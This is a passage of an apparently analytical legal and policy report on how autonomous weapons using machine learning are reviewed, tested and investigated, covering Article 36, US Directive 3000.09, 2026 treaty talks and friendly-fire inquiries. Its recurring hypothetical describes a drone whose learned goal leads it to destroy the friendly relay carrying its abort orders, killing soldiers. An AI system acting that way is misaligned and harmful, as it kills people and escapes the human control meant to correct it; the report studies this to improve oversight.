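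According to the ICRC, armies already use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. A reviewer who has doubts about a drone can restrict it to such areas, which is the usual remedy for an unpredictable weapon. But this restriction makes matters worse for the army's own soldiers, who are still there, because it removes much of the legal reason to investigate the drone's behaviour.

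Article 36 covers all the international law that binds a state, so Buchan argues that reviewers must consider human rights law. Buchan's examples concern surveillance and privacy, but the right to life is more relevant to harm to a state's own forces. Human rights treaties require a state to protect the lives of people within its jurisdiction, and the UK Supreme Court accepted in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) that those people can include the state's soldiers abroad.

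Suppose tests showed that a drone attacked friendly relays on one flight in 50, and the ministry fielded it near staffed relays without warning anyone. That might well violate the soldiers' right to life, so a reviewer who had seen the tests should object or impose a condition. The argument for objecting is weaker if nobody has run the tests. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the duty to protect life can extend to risks the authorities ought to have known about, which gives European states some reason to run them. But a duty to take reasonable care of soldiers does not obviously amount to a rule against using a weapon, and courts tend to give armies wide leeway in war.

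**Duties to allies.** A state's treaties with its allies also bind it, so if an agreement on a joint force set safety standards for weapons, the reviewer would have to apply them. However, agreements between allies more often settle who pays after an accident, and no well-established general rule prohibits fielding a weapon that might accidentally hurt an ally's troops. The allied soldier's own government would not have had to review the relay-station drone either, because it neither bought nor used the drone.

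Buchan, drawing on the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews, writes that a reviewer must be able to understand evidence such as test results, health assessments and technical specifications. The guide recommends consulting military, medical and engineering experts, any of whom might notice that a weapon endangers its users. But the reviewer needs their evidence to answer legal questions, such as whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or whether soldiers can aim it, and Article 36 does not oblige the reviewer to act on anything else the experts find.

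A state can choose to go further than Article 36 requires. Australia's guide allows a reviewer to find a weapon generally lawful and attach "employment considerations" for commanders. A reviewer could presumably use these to warn against flying a drone near friendly transmitters, but omitting the warning would probably not breach Article 36.

### Reviewing a weapon that learned its behaviour

A lawyer who does want to know how a weapon that uses machine learning will behave faces further problems. Tests may show that the weapon reliably tells soldiers from civilians, but if nobody can explain why, Buchan writes, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". The training data may be incomplete, biased or artificial, so the weapon may act unpredictably in new surroundings. The ridge with the relay was one such place for the relay-station drone.

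Buchan would require the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to limit the weapon to defence, to stable environments or to use under direct human control. If such limits would not work, the reviewer may have to reject it. Applied strictly, this standard would probably keep most weapons that use machine learning out of offensive operations.

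The law accepts artillery although armies know only roughly how widely shells scatter, but a good test record may not justify accepting a learned weapon on the same basis. Physics explains why shells scatter and how wind or altitude will change the pattern, so gunners can adjust for a new place. A learned weapon's failure rate measured on a test range may not apply to a mountain ridge, and there may be no theory for correcting it. The ICRC addresses a version of the argument for relying on statistical predictions when it discusses swarms, whose behaviour engineers can describe only in probabilities. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects.

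A lawyer can still understand much of the relevant evidence. Nobody can tell whether a weapon is lawful from the millions of numbers in a neural network, but the formula that scored the relay-station drone was short enough to explain in a sentence. The lawyer could also ask for a plain description of the simulator's contents and a list of the ways the trials differed from the places where the army expected to fight. Buchan says that reviewers must be able to understand a system's training and may need to consult the company that built it. By that standard, the lawyer in the relay-station case knew too little to approve the drone, having never learned how the scoring worked.

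#### When a retrained weapon counts as new

Article 36 applies to new weapons, but a weapon that uses machine learning can change after a lawyer has approved it. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Australia's guide provides for reviews throughout an autonomous weapon's life, and Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders have argued for something similar. Buchan disagrees and would require a new review only after a material change, such as when software built to defend a state's own networks gains the ability to hack back into the enemy's, but not when engineers make a drone lighter to save fuel.

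This test is hard to apply to retraining. A retrained drone may have the same airframe, manual and mission as before, and engineers cannot always tell from the change in training whether its behaviour has changed. The CoinRun experiment showed that a small change to the training levels can greatly alter the goal a program learns to pursue. An army would have to test a retrained drone to learn whether the change was material, and those tests would already be a good part of the new review. It would be safer to treat every retrained system as new until tests showed otherwise, but this would be a heavy burden for an army that retrained its drones every few weeks to keep up with enemy jamming.

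### The 2026 treaty talks

States had a chance to clarify these duties in 2026, when they met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts, which had been discussing autonomous weapons since at least 2017, was finishing a three-year round of work. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair later said the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

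The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In August the ICRC (2026) had called the draft definition workable and urged states not to weaken it. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that this would have excluded, for instance, a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery. Without that requirement, Sari writes, equipment that is not itself a weapon might count as part of one because it can contribute to the choice of targets. Article 36 might then require states to review that equipment. Sari says it is unclear whether the experts intended this.

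Paragraph 37 of the report also deals with legal reviews, but at least one government, Türkiye, made clear that it accepted no new duty. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the final day, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. It added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Türkiye was presumably worried about trade secrets, but source code and training data are among the things that a reviewer of a weapon that uses machine learning would most want to see.

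Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, had hoped for more and asked in March for the section on weapons reviews to become the basis for legal rules. In another statement it welcomed a line in the draft recognising that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. That principle would stop a ministry from blaming the drone for the deaths at the relay station, but it would not help anyone decide whether the company, the programme office, the lawyer or the commander was responsible.

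The matter then went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended in the early hours of 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft grew weaker. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft had become a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

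The conference therefore created no new duty on legal reviews or accountability, and Article 36 remains as it was in 1977. States have not settled the future instrument's content or legal status, and any one of them can block it.

### The relay-station drone under review

If the ministry in the relay-station case belongs to a state that has joined the Protocol, its duty to review the drone began when it first paid the company to work on the design, when the scoring formula would have been easy to change. If the lawyer's review after the acceptance trials was the only one, that state had already broken Article 36. Even an early review might not have saved the crew, because it could have been brief and did not have to cover the scoring.

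On the usual reading of Article 36, the lawyer was right to approve the drone and had no duty to ask about friendly relays. On the ICRC's stricter reading, the lawyer should have asked what else could trigger a strike and would probably have learned about the jammers. A good follow-up would have been to ask whether the drone might also attack a mobile-phone mast or television transmitter that interfered with its signals. The goal that endangered the relay crew could also endanger civilians, a solid legal reason to investigate. But the approval already excluded areas with civilians, so the lawyer could have decided that the problem was solved.

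Telling commanders which conditions the approval covered would have been a simpler precaution, and it might have worked even if nobody had understood the drone's goal. Buchan describes an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well in rougher conditions. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only where it works. Participants in a 2023 expert meeting at the University of Queensland, whose report Buchan quotes, wanted users to know the conditions that a review had assumed, including the "command and control arrangements". In the relay-station case, the lawyer could have written that every trial had used a direct radio link and that the approval covered only direct links. The battalion commander would then have known that putting a relay on the ridge took the drone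 outside its approval.

It is less clear whether the move to the mountains required a new review. The drone had not changed, so neither the ICRC's test nor Buchan's material-change test clearly applies. Using a relay also looks more like a unit's tactics than a new method of warfare. The British Ministry of Defence set a broader rule in 2016, which requires another review when forces change how they use a system. Under that rule, a British battalion would have found it much harder to justify not asking for a review. Sari's wide reading of the September definition might make the relay a component of the weapon, although this relay carried the operator's orders and did not help find targets.

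Article 36 would do little to help the dead soldiers' families. The state owes the duty to the other parties to the Protocol, and the article gives individuals no right to compensation. The families might still want the review as evidence of what the ministry knew, but they would probably struggle to get it because governments tend to classify these documents.

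## National rules for approving and testing autonomous weapons

Article 36 does not require a state to check whether a weapon is safe for its own soldiers, so that job falls to the ministry that buys it. The United States has published unusually detailed rules on this in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The directive is internal policy that applies throughout the department. The department can rewrite it without Congress's approval, and the directive sets no penalty for an official who wrongly approves a weapon.

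### What counts as a failure

The directive's purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and both terms cover harm to a force's own side. An unintended engagement is any use of force against people or things that US commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". This definition applies to soldiers and civilians alike, so it covers the three soldiers at the relay.

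The directive's definition of a failure includes an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Goal misbehaviour fits this a little awkwardly, since the relay-station drone was able to leave the relay alone but did not. But the directive lists causes of failure only as examples, including coding errors, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", and a drone that kills friendly soldiers has plainly not performed as its users intended.

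These definitions do not cover all harm to a military's own forces. A drone that crashes into its own side's fuel store has failed, but it has arguably not used force against anyone. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, so it probably did not apply to the Navy drone boat that capsized its towboat in California, unless that boat carried weapons. General safety standards cover such accidents.

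The department must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but need not eliminate them. The directive gives no number and leaves the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. If 300 trials pass without a failure, a failure rate of up to 1% is still possible, and nobody can say whether that is acceptable without a threshold.

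### Which weapons need senior approval

In the United States, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development starts once the preliminary design is done. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, must approve the weapon both times. The third approval comes from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development, and from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

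Four groups of weapons can skip this senior review and go through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only equipment, such as incoming missiles
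- weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles under the same conditions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The defensive weapons on this list resemble ones that armies have used for decades, but they can still harm their own side, as the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 showed.

### What the officials must verify

At the development review, the three officials look mainly at designs and plans. They must verify that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. The weapon must be designed to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions and, if it cannot, to stop or ask the operator. The design and the plan for using the weapon must also take account of "risks to non-targets". Plans for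 realistic testing must be in place, and a lawyer must have completed a preliminary review.

At the fielding review, the officials check that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need suitable training and controls they can understand. The service also needs a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could lead to failures.

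The limits on time and place would not have saved the relay crew, because the drone struck the relay during the mission and inside the drone's operating area. The rule on non-targets is more useful, since the crew were clearly non-targets. But it appears only in the list for the development review, which may take place before there is a finished drone to test.

Separate testing rules apply to every weapon under the directive, including those exempt from senior review. Testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the closest the directive comes to naming goal misbehaviour. The directive does not explain the phrase, so a good tester could take it as an instruction to look for wrong goals, but a less curious one could satisfy it by checking that drones in a swarm do not collide. Another rule requires tests to confirm that the AI is robust "according to design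 requirements". The relay-station drone might well have passed, since its requirement measured little besides destroyed radars.

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees tests of autonomous weapons during development. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, sets standards for later trials. A December 2024 manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, deals specifically with AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But the director approves test plans only for major programmes and others designated for the office's oversight. A cheap drone may fall into neither group, in which case the service acquiring it will largely plan the tests itself.

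In a separate review, the department's lawyers must decide before fielding whether the weapon is lawful under all applicable domestic and international law, including law beyond the laws of war. The senior officials must also judge whether it is safe enough to use.

### When the weapon or its surroundings change

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Only tests can show whether a retrained drone differs "substantially", a difficulty that also arises under Article 36.

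The directive does require tests after smaller changes, as directed by the operational test office. Testers must check that a software update has not weakened critical safety features, and they must identify any new "operating states", or conditions the system can be in. Identifying new states works well for a conventional program with a list of modes. It is harder for a drone that relies on machine learning, because an update can change what the drone attacks within a mode without changing the list.

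An army that discovers a dangerous behaviour in its drones will want to retrain them within days, and the directive treats the ability to do so as a safety measure. But if the army does not repeat its trials after retraining, it could stop the drones from attacking relays and unknowingly introduce a different fault.

### Waivers and an unused review

In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not remove the duty to test. Congress now requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver should last. The same section adds legal reviews to the reports that Congress receives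 on lethal autonomous weapons.

The review seems to have gone unused for a decade. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Before the directive was revised in 2023, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had triggered the full process. Nine months after the revised directive took effect, DefenseScoop (2023) found that the department was still saying little about reviews.

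This record may mean that the United States had no weapon that needed the review, or that programmes designed or labelled their weapons to avoid it. Outsiders cannot tell which, and Human Rights Watch complained that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs review. Under the 2023 text, the service that wants the weapon submits it, and a working group advises on borderline cases if the service asks. Department guidance is also supposed to require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, so that an investigator could at least identify who made it. As Breaking Defense reported, the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

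### Whether the 2023 rules still apply

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Donald Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) described the department's next steps on drones in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* without mentioning a new directive, but this is weak evidence either way. The memorandum did not cancel the 2023 directive, which stays in force until the department replaces it.

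The memorandum indicates what a new version of the directive should contain. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". This comes closer to describing goal misbehaviour than anything in the current directive. But the definition covers only whether engineers can give a system a goal, not whether that goal is complete, so the relay-station drone might still meet it. The company gave the drone the objective of destroying radars, and it pursued that objective very well.

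The updated directive is also supposed to ensure the adoption of "AI systems that respect the chain of command". This wording may have been aimed at AI companies that restrict how the military uses their products, but a drone that destroys the source of its abort orders would fail the standard on any reading. Soldiers' families could not enforce this standard in court, however, because the memorandum expressly creates no legal rights against the government.

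### British and Australian rules

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (version 1.1, November 2024). The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises it as requiring "appropriate human oversight". It covers military AI in general, so it can apply to systems that the US directive excludes, such as unarmed boats. Each major defence organisation names a Responsible AI Senior Officer, project teams assess the ethical risks, and the riskiest projects need more senior approval. Separate safety rules make named individuals accountable for risks to life.

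The British defence ministry's ethical principles require AI to be reliable, robust and secure, and require staff to guard against unexpected or unintended harm. They do not mention systems with the wrong goal. The harm they cover is not limited to civilians, so a British team that ignored the danger to its own soldiers would be misapplying them.

Australia has relied more on its legal reviews and the ordinary stages of buying a weapon. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it described these stages as a system of control that runs from design and testing through training to evaluation after use. A military lawyer reviews the weapon, and the head of the service that will use it decides whether to accept it based on the trial results. Several people could therefore notice a problem, but none has to certify that a weapon that uses machine learning has the right goal.

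| Check | Who signs | Main evidence | Words that could cover goal misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| US development review | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman | Design, test plans, preliminary legal review | "Risks to non-targets" |
| US fielding review | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman | Test results, training, monitoring, legal review | "Unintended system behaviors" |
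| US operational testing | Test director for major and designated programmes; otherwise mainly the service | Realistic trials | "Unanticipated emergent behavior" |
| UK JSP 936 | Responsible officers, with riskier projects going higher | Ethical risk assessment, testing | Reliability; unintended harm |
| Australian practice | Reviewing lawyer; head of the service | Legal review, acceptance trials | General duties to test and review |

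If the relay-station ministry and its ally both belonged to NATO, the alliance's AI principles would also apply. These call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The ally could cite them in a complaint about its soldier's death, but they do not assign anyone to run a test.

### The push for speed

The US rules depend on people with the time and authority to insist on tests, and the Pentagon has been making it harder for them to do so. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying that much of its work was redundant and not required by law. The department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

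On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the defence department, issued an AI strategy titled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth as writing in a memo to commanders that "speed wins" and that the dangers of going too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system has the goals its makers intended. If Hegseth meant it that way, he was accepting a risk that systems would pursue other goals. But the surrounding sentences are about how quickly the department adopts technology, so the word could also refer to agreement among its offices. Under either reading, a programme manager could cite the sentence to justify skipping a test.

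Hegseth's counter-drone policy affects reviewers more directly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that a memo dated 28 September aimed to shorten safety reviews and other delays, and told approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk. A corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrected version also routes completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser.

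A reviewer who asks for another month of testing must therefore document the danger of waiting. Requiring the same for the danger of approving too early would make the choice fairer. The imbalance matters for friendly fire because counter-drone weapons often operate on bases full of friendly people and aircraft. Many of those with autonomous modes would also qualify for the directive's exemption for defending bases, which leaves ordinary safety reviews as one of the main remaining checks. One benefit of the policy is that the task force will also collect hazard assessments and safety measures that every service can use.

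The Pentagon is also reorganising who buys and manages these weapons. In mid-2026 Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with some of the powers of a military service (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). It is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a command of this kind, but the officials setting it up have written that the Secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law.

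Concentrating responsibility could help in a case like the relay station, where the people who knew how the drone behaved never spoke to the people who knew where the relay was. But if leaders judge an organisation by how fast it fields drones, it has little incentive to look for reasons to hold one back. The 2023 directive does not list such a command among the bodies that must submit weapons for senior review, although its general scope covers every part of the department. An update could easily fix this omission.

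#### The arguments for and against

The department also argues for speed as a way to protect soldiers' lives. Hegseth calls small drones "the defining threat of our time", and a base can lose people while it waits for approval to use a counter-drone weapon. The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that kept the best technology from the troops. Outside the government, CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every autonomous weapon it uses in Ukraine. In its brief, CSIS still calls for evaluation, recommending that US forces experiment during exercises and study where their systems fail.

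Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). His first question was how the new directive would prevent it. He also raised the possibility that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people to get a host country to restrict or close US bases.

In January the Pentagon moved to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its restriction on fully autonomous weapons, the department took coercive action against it, the Arms Control Association reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called frontier AI "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The paper also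 says that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in such weapons. A company's refusal is an unusual safety check, but its engineers may know things about a system that no reviewing official does.

The argument for speed is a much stronger reason to skip some tests than others. If troops badly need a weapon, delaying it for a year of live trials could lead to more deaths than the trials prevent. But placing a friendly relay within the weapon's reach in a simulator would probably take days, and reading the scoring formula would take an afternoon. Neither side's case gives much reason to skip such quick checks.

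Fielding weapons quickly also works better if the military records what goes wrong. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Other units could then learn from an incident such as a drone turning towards a friendly relay and being stopped in time. The bill would also put the directive's review process into law, require weapons to keep records of how they select targets, and give the operational test office a larger role despite the proposed cut to its budget. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The bill will not be binding unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

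### Which signature should have required the test

If the ministry in the relay-station case had followed the US directive, its programme office would first have had to classify the drone. A drone that hunts for any radar in an area is autonomous, because a general type of target does not count as a specific group. But the battalion launched its drone against one particular group of radars, and an office in a hurry could argue that the drone was intended only for such missions, which would make it semi-autonomous. The definition depends on the weapon's intended use, and nobody intended this one to attack a relay. A weapon with the wrong goal could therefore miss senior review because its makers were unaware of that goal.

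If the drone did go to senior review, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering was best placed to require a test with the command link cut. That official must verify the test plans before development and oversees developmental testing, with particular attention to unintended engagements. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, so the Under Secretary should not have approved a plan that never interrupted the link. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment could also have noticed the missing test before fielding. The operational test director could have required the test too, if the programme was on that office's oversight list.

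An ordinary test of how the drone behaves when it loses its communications link might still have missed the problem. Testers would probably have jammed the signal and checked whether the drone carried on, returned or stopped. If it had destroyed the jammer, they might have counted this as a success. To expose the drone's goal, they would have needed to put a friendly source of orders where the drone could attack it. The directive does not specifically require this, although its rules on non-targets and emergent behaviour would justify such a test if someone thought of it.

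The move to the mountains may not have triggered a new senior review, because the drone had not been modified. But the army had to watch for changes in the operating environment that called for more testing, and the regional commander had to ensure that forces used the drone consistently with its testing and approval. Sending orders through a relay did not match the trial conditions, but the battalion commander could hardly have known this unless the army had passed those conditions on.

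An urgent-need waiver would have removed the requirement for the under secretaries' signatures but not the duty to test. That duty would then have rested mainly with the army, which was itself waiting for the drone.

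## How friendly-fire incidents are investigated

If testing and approval both fail to reveal that a drone has the wrong goal, the problem may not be found until the drone has killed someone. US forces conduct two separate investigations of every friendly-fire incident. The safety investigation is meant only to prevent a repeat. The legal investigation gathers facts that the military can publish or use in disciplinary action and compensation claims.

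### The two American investigations

The main rules are in Department of Defense Instruction 6055.07, *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011). Semper Admin Portal's *DODI 6055.07*, a reference page for Marines, listed it as active in May 2026. The instruction's definition of friendly fire covers only mistakes that US or friendly forces make while fighting an enemy or firing at what they think is one. It includes destroyed equipment as well as casualties.

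The relay-station deaths fit this definition because the drone was on a mission against enemy radars. The drone boat that capsized its towboat in California was not in combat, so it fell under the ordinary accident rules, which set the depth of an inquiry mostly by deaths, injuries and cost. If a drone turned towards a friendly relay and its operator stopped it in time, the instruction would class this as a "near miss" and leave it to each service. This is unfortunate, because a near miss may reveal that a drone has the wrong goal before anyone is hurt.

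| | Safety investigation | Legal investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | Normally the service that suffered the greatest loss | The combatant commander, who leads US forces in a region |
| Who carries it out | A board, with outsiders to the incident where possible | An officer or board, under the service rules the commander selects |
| What it protects | Confidential statements and the investigators' own analysis | Mainly the right not to incriminate oneself, and legal privileges |
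| What the military may do with the results | Prevent accidents | Discipline people, settle claims, inform the public |

Army legal investigations follow the Department of the Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016), usually called AR 15-6. The Navy and Marine Corps use the Manual of the Judge Advocate General, and the Air Force has its own instruction. The Army investigator of a serious incident must be at least a major or a fairly senior civilian, and must normally outrank anyone whose conduct is in question. Every investigation has a legal adviser. Assistants can supply technical knowledge, but the Army does not have to appoint anyone who understands machine learning.

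An Army investigator needs only to find that the evidence for a conclusion outweighs the evidence against it, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. The commander who reviews the report, usually the one who ordered it, may then reject or rewrite the findings if the evidence allows. Commanders should not order inquiries into their own decisions and must pass such cases to a superior. This could matter in the relay-station case, where the regional commander would normally order the legal investigation. That commander was also responsible under Directive 3000.09 for how forces used the drone, and so might be someone the investigators should examine.

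Safety investigators can promise confidentiality to a witness in a friendly-fire case so that people will admit mistakes quickly. They must make the promise explicitly and to one person at a time. The military may not use the protected statement for discipline or to decide a claim, and it resists releasing such statements in court. If the witness tells the legal investigator the same thing, that second statement is not protected. The safety and legal teams share the site, the wreckage and factual documents, but nobody may serve on both.

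When an ally is involved, the instruction calls for a single combined safety board whose members the countries agree on. If the ally cannot protect confidential statements as the United States does, American investigators may not promise confidentiality at all. The death of the allied soldier at the relay could therefore make the other witnesses less frank.

#### What families receive and what changes afterwards

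When a soldier dies, the investigating organisation must tell the service's casualty office what kind of investigation it is running and update the office every 30 days. It must also tell the office whom the family can contact, how they can get the report and how they can question a qualified person. The family receives the legal report with secret and private material removed. The safety board's conclusions normally stay closed for at least 30 years unless a safety centre removes everything that identifies the accident. Even the leaders of the congressional armed services committees may read the protected parts only at a briefing, and may not pass them on.

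The Army can use evidence from the legal investigation to remove an officer from a post or take other administrative action. It must generally show the soldier the evidence first and allow at least ten days for a reply. If safety investigators find evidence of a crime that helped cause the accident, they must stop, preserve the evidence and alert the authorities.

Changes to equipment come mainly through safety investigations. For serious accidents involving a weapon system, the safety report must include the programme office's hazard analysis and recommend changes to the equipment. Investigators can also send other units an urgent warning before they finish, once the combatant commander has endorsed it. In the relay-station case, they could warn every battalion to keep relays out of the drone's reach.

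The system for sharing lessons across the services looks neglected. The Defense Department's instruction still makes US Joint Forces Command responsible for the joint database of friendly-fire causes, even though the Pentagon closed that command in 2011. The Joint Staff took over much of the command's work, but the department did not correct this when it amended the instruction in 2019.

### British inquiries and the Hull inquest

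Britain also has an internal military inquiry, and adds a public hearing before an independent judicial officer.

In Britain, the internal investigation is the service inquiry, which replaced the board of inquiry in 2008. A panel establishes what happened and recommends ways to prevent it from happening again, without deciding who is to blame. Military courts generally cannot use a witness's evidence to the panel against that witness. The inquiry resembles the American safety investigation, but the British Ministry of Defence often publishes the panel's report with sensitive passages removed.

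The coroner's inquest is the public part of the investigation. When the body of a soldier who died violently abroad returns to England or Wales, a coroner must investigate and normally hears evidence in open court. The coroner decides who died, and when, where and how. The coroner may not name anyone as criminally or civilly liable, but can conclude that the killing was unlawful. A coroner who sees a continuing danger can write to whoever could remove it, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. American military families have no routine equivalent of this hearing.

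An inquest is much weaker when an ally controls the evidence, as the case of Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull showed. On 28 March 2003, two American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a British armoured convoy near Basra, Iraq, and killed Hull. The pilots had seen the orange panels that marked the vehicles as friendly but mistook them for rockets. A cockpit video recorded the attack and the pilots' conversation. The British defence ministry had a copy, but the United States owned the recording and would not let the coroner, Andrew Walker, play it in court.

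*The Sun* published the video in February 2007, and the US government then agreed to let the inquest use it. The pilots never gave evidence. In March, Walker concluded that the killing was unlawful, a finding that then required proof beyond reasonable doubt. American officials, who had seen the same video, maintained that it was an accident and that the pilots had followed procedure.

If the allied soldier at the relay were British, a coroner would face the same problem, but the evidence would be harder to obtain and interpret. Another government would own the drone's records and could classify them, while a foreign company would hold the details of the drone's training. A leak would also help less, because a court would need experts and a simulator to interpret a neural network, whereas anyone who watched the Hull video could follow what the pilots believed.

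### USS Gettysburg

The US Navy, for example, investigated the cruiser USS Gettysburg after the ship fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 and hit one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the 152-page investigation, which the Navy published in redacted form in December 2025.

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air and missile defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escort ships. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the group had been in the Red Sea for a week and had launched its first attack on the Houthis in Yemen hours before the shootdown. The Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, so commanders switched some of the strike jets to air defence. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his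 superiors to voice concern.

Two systems should have allowed the crew to identify friendly aircraft. Link 16, the data network that ships and jets use to share information, had been unreliable for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening. The ship's Identification Friend or Foe equipment also had repeated faults, and the group had done little about them. As the jets came back, people on Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's systems showed two of the jets still in the air as "unknown".

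The two aviators in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected. The second crew tried to outrun the missile fired at them, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the ship's crew had taken for an enemy cruise missile, but almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave the order to stop.

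#### What the investigators concluded

The investigators placed most of the blame on Hodges. His decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. The Washington Times (2025) adds that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly. Hodges had lost situational awareness, and the team in the ship's command centre could not help him regain it.

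The investigators also looked well beyond the captain. Gettysburg and Truman had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. One official in the group would have liked a joint training sail of more than two days, and said that crews had to work down a list with no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. Planners had not sent that night's air-defence briefing to every unit involved. The crew trusted the ship's technology too much, holding what the investigators called a "false belief" that Link 16 and the identification equipment were working properly. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

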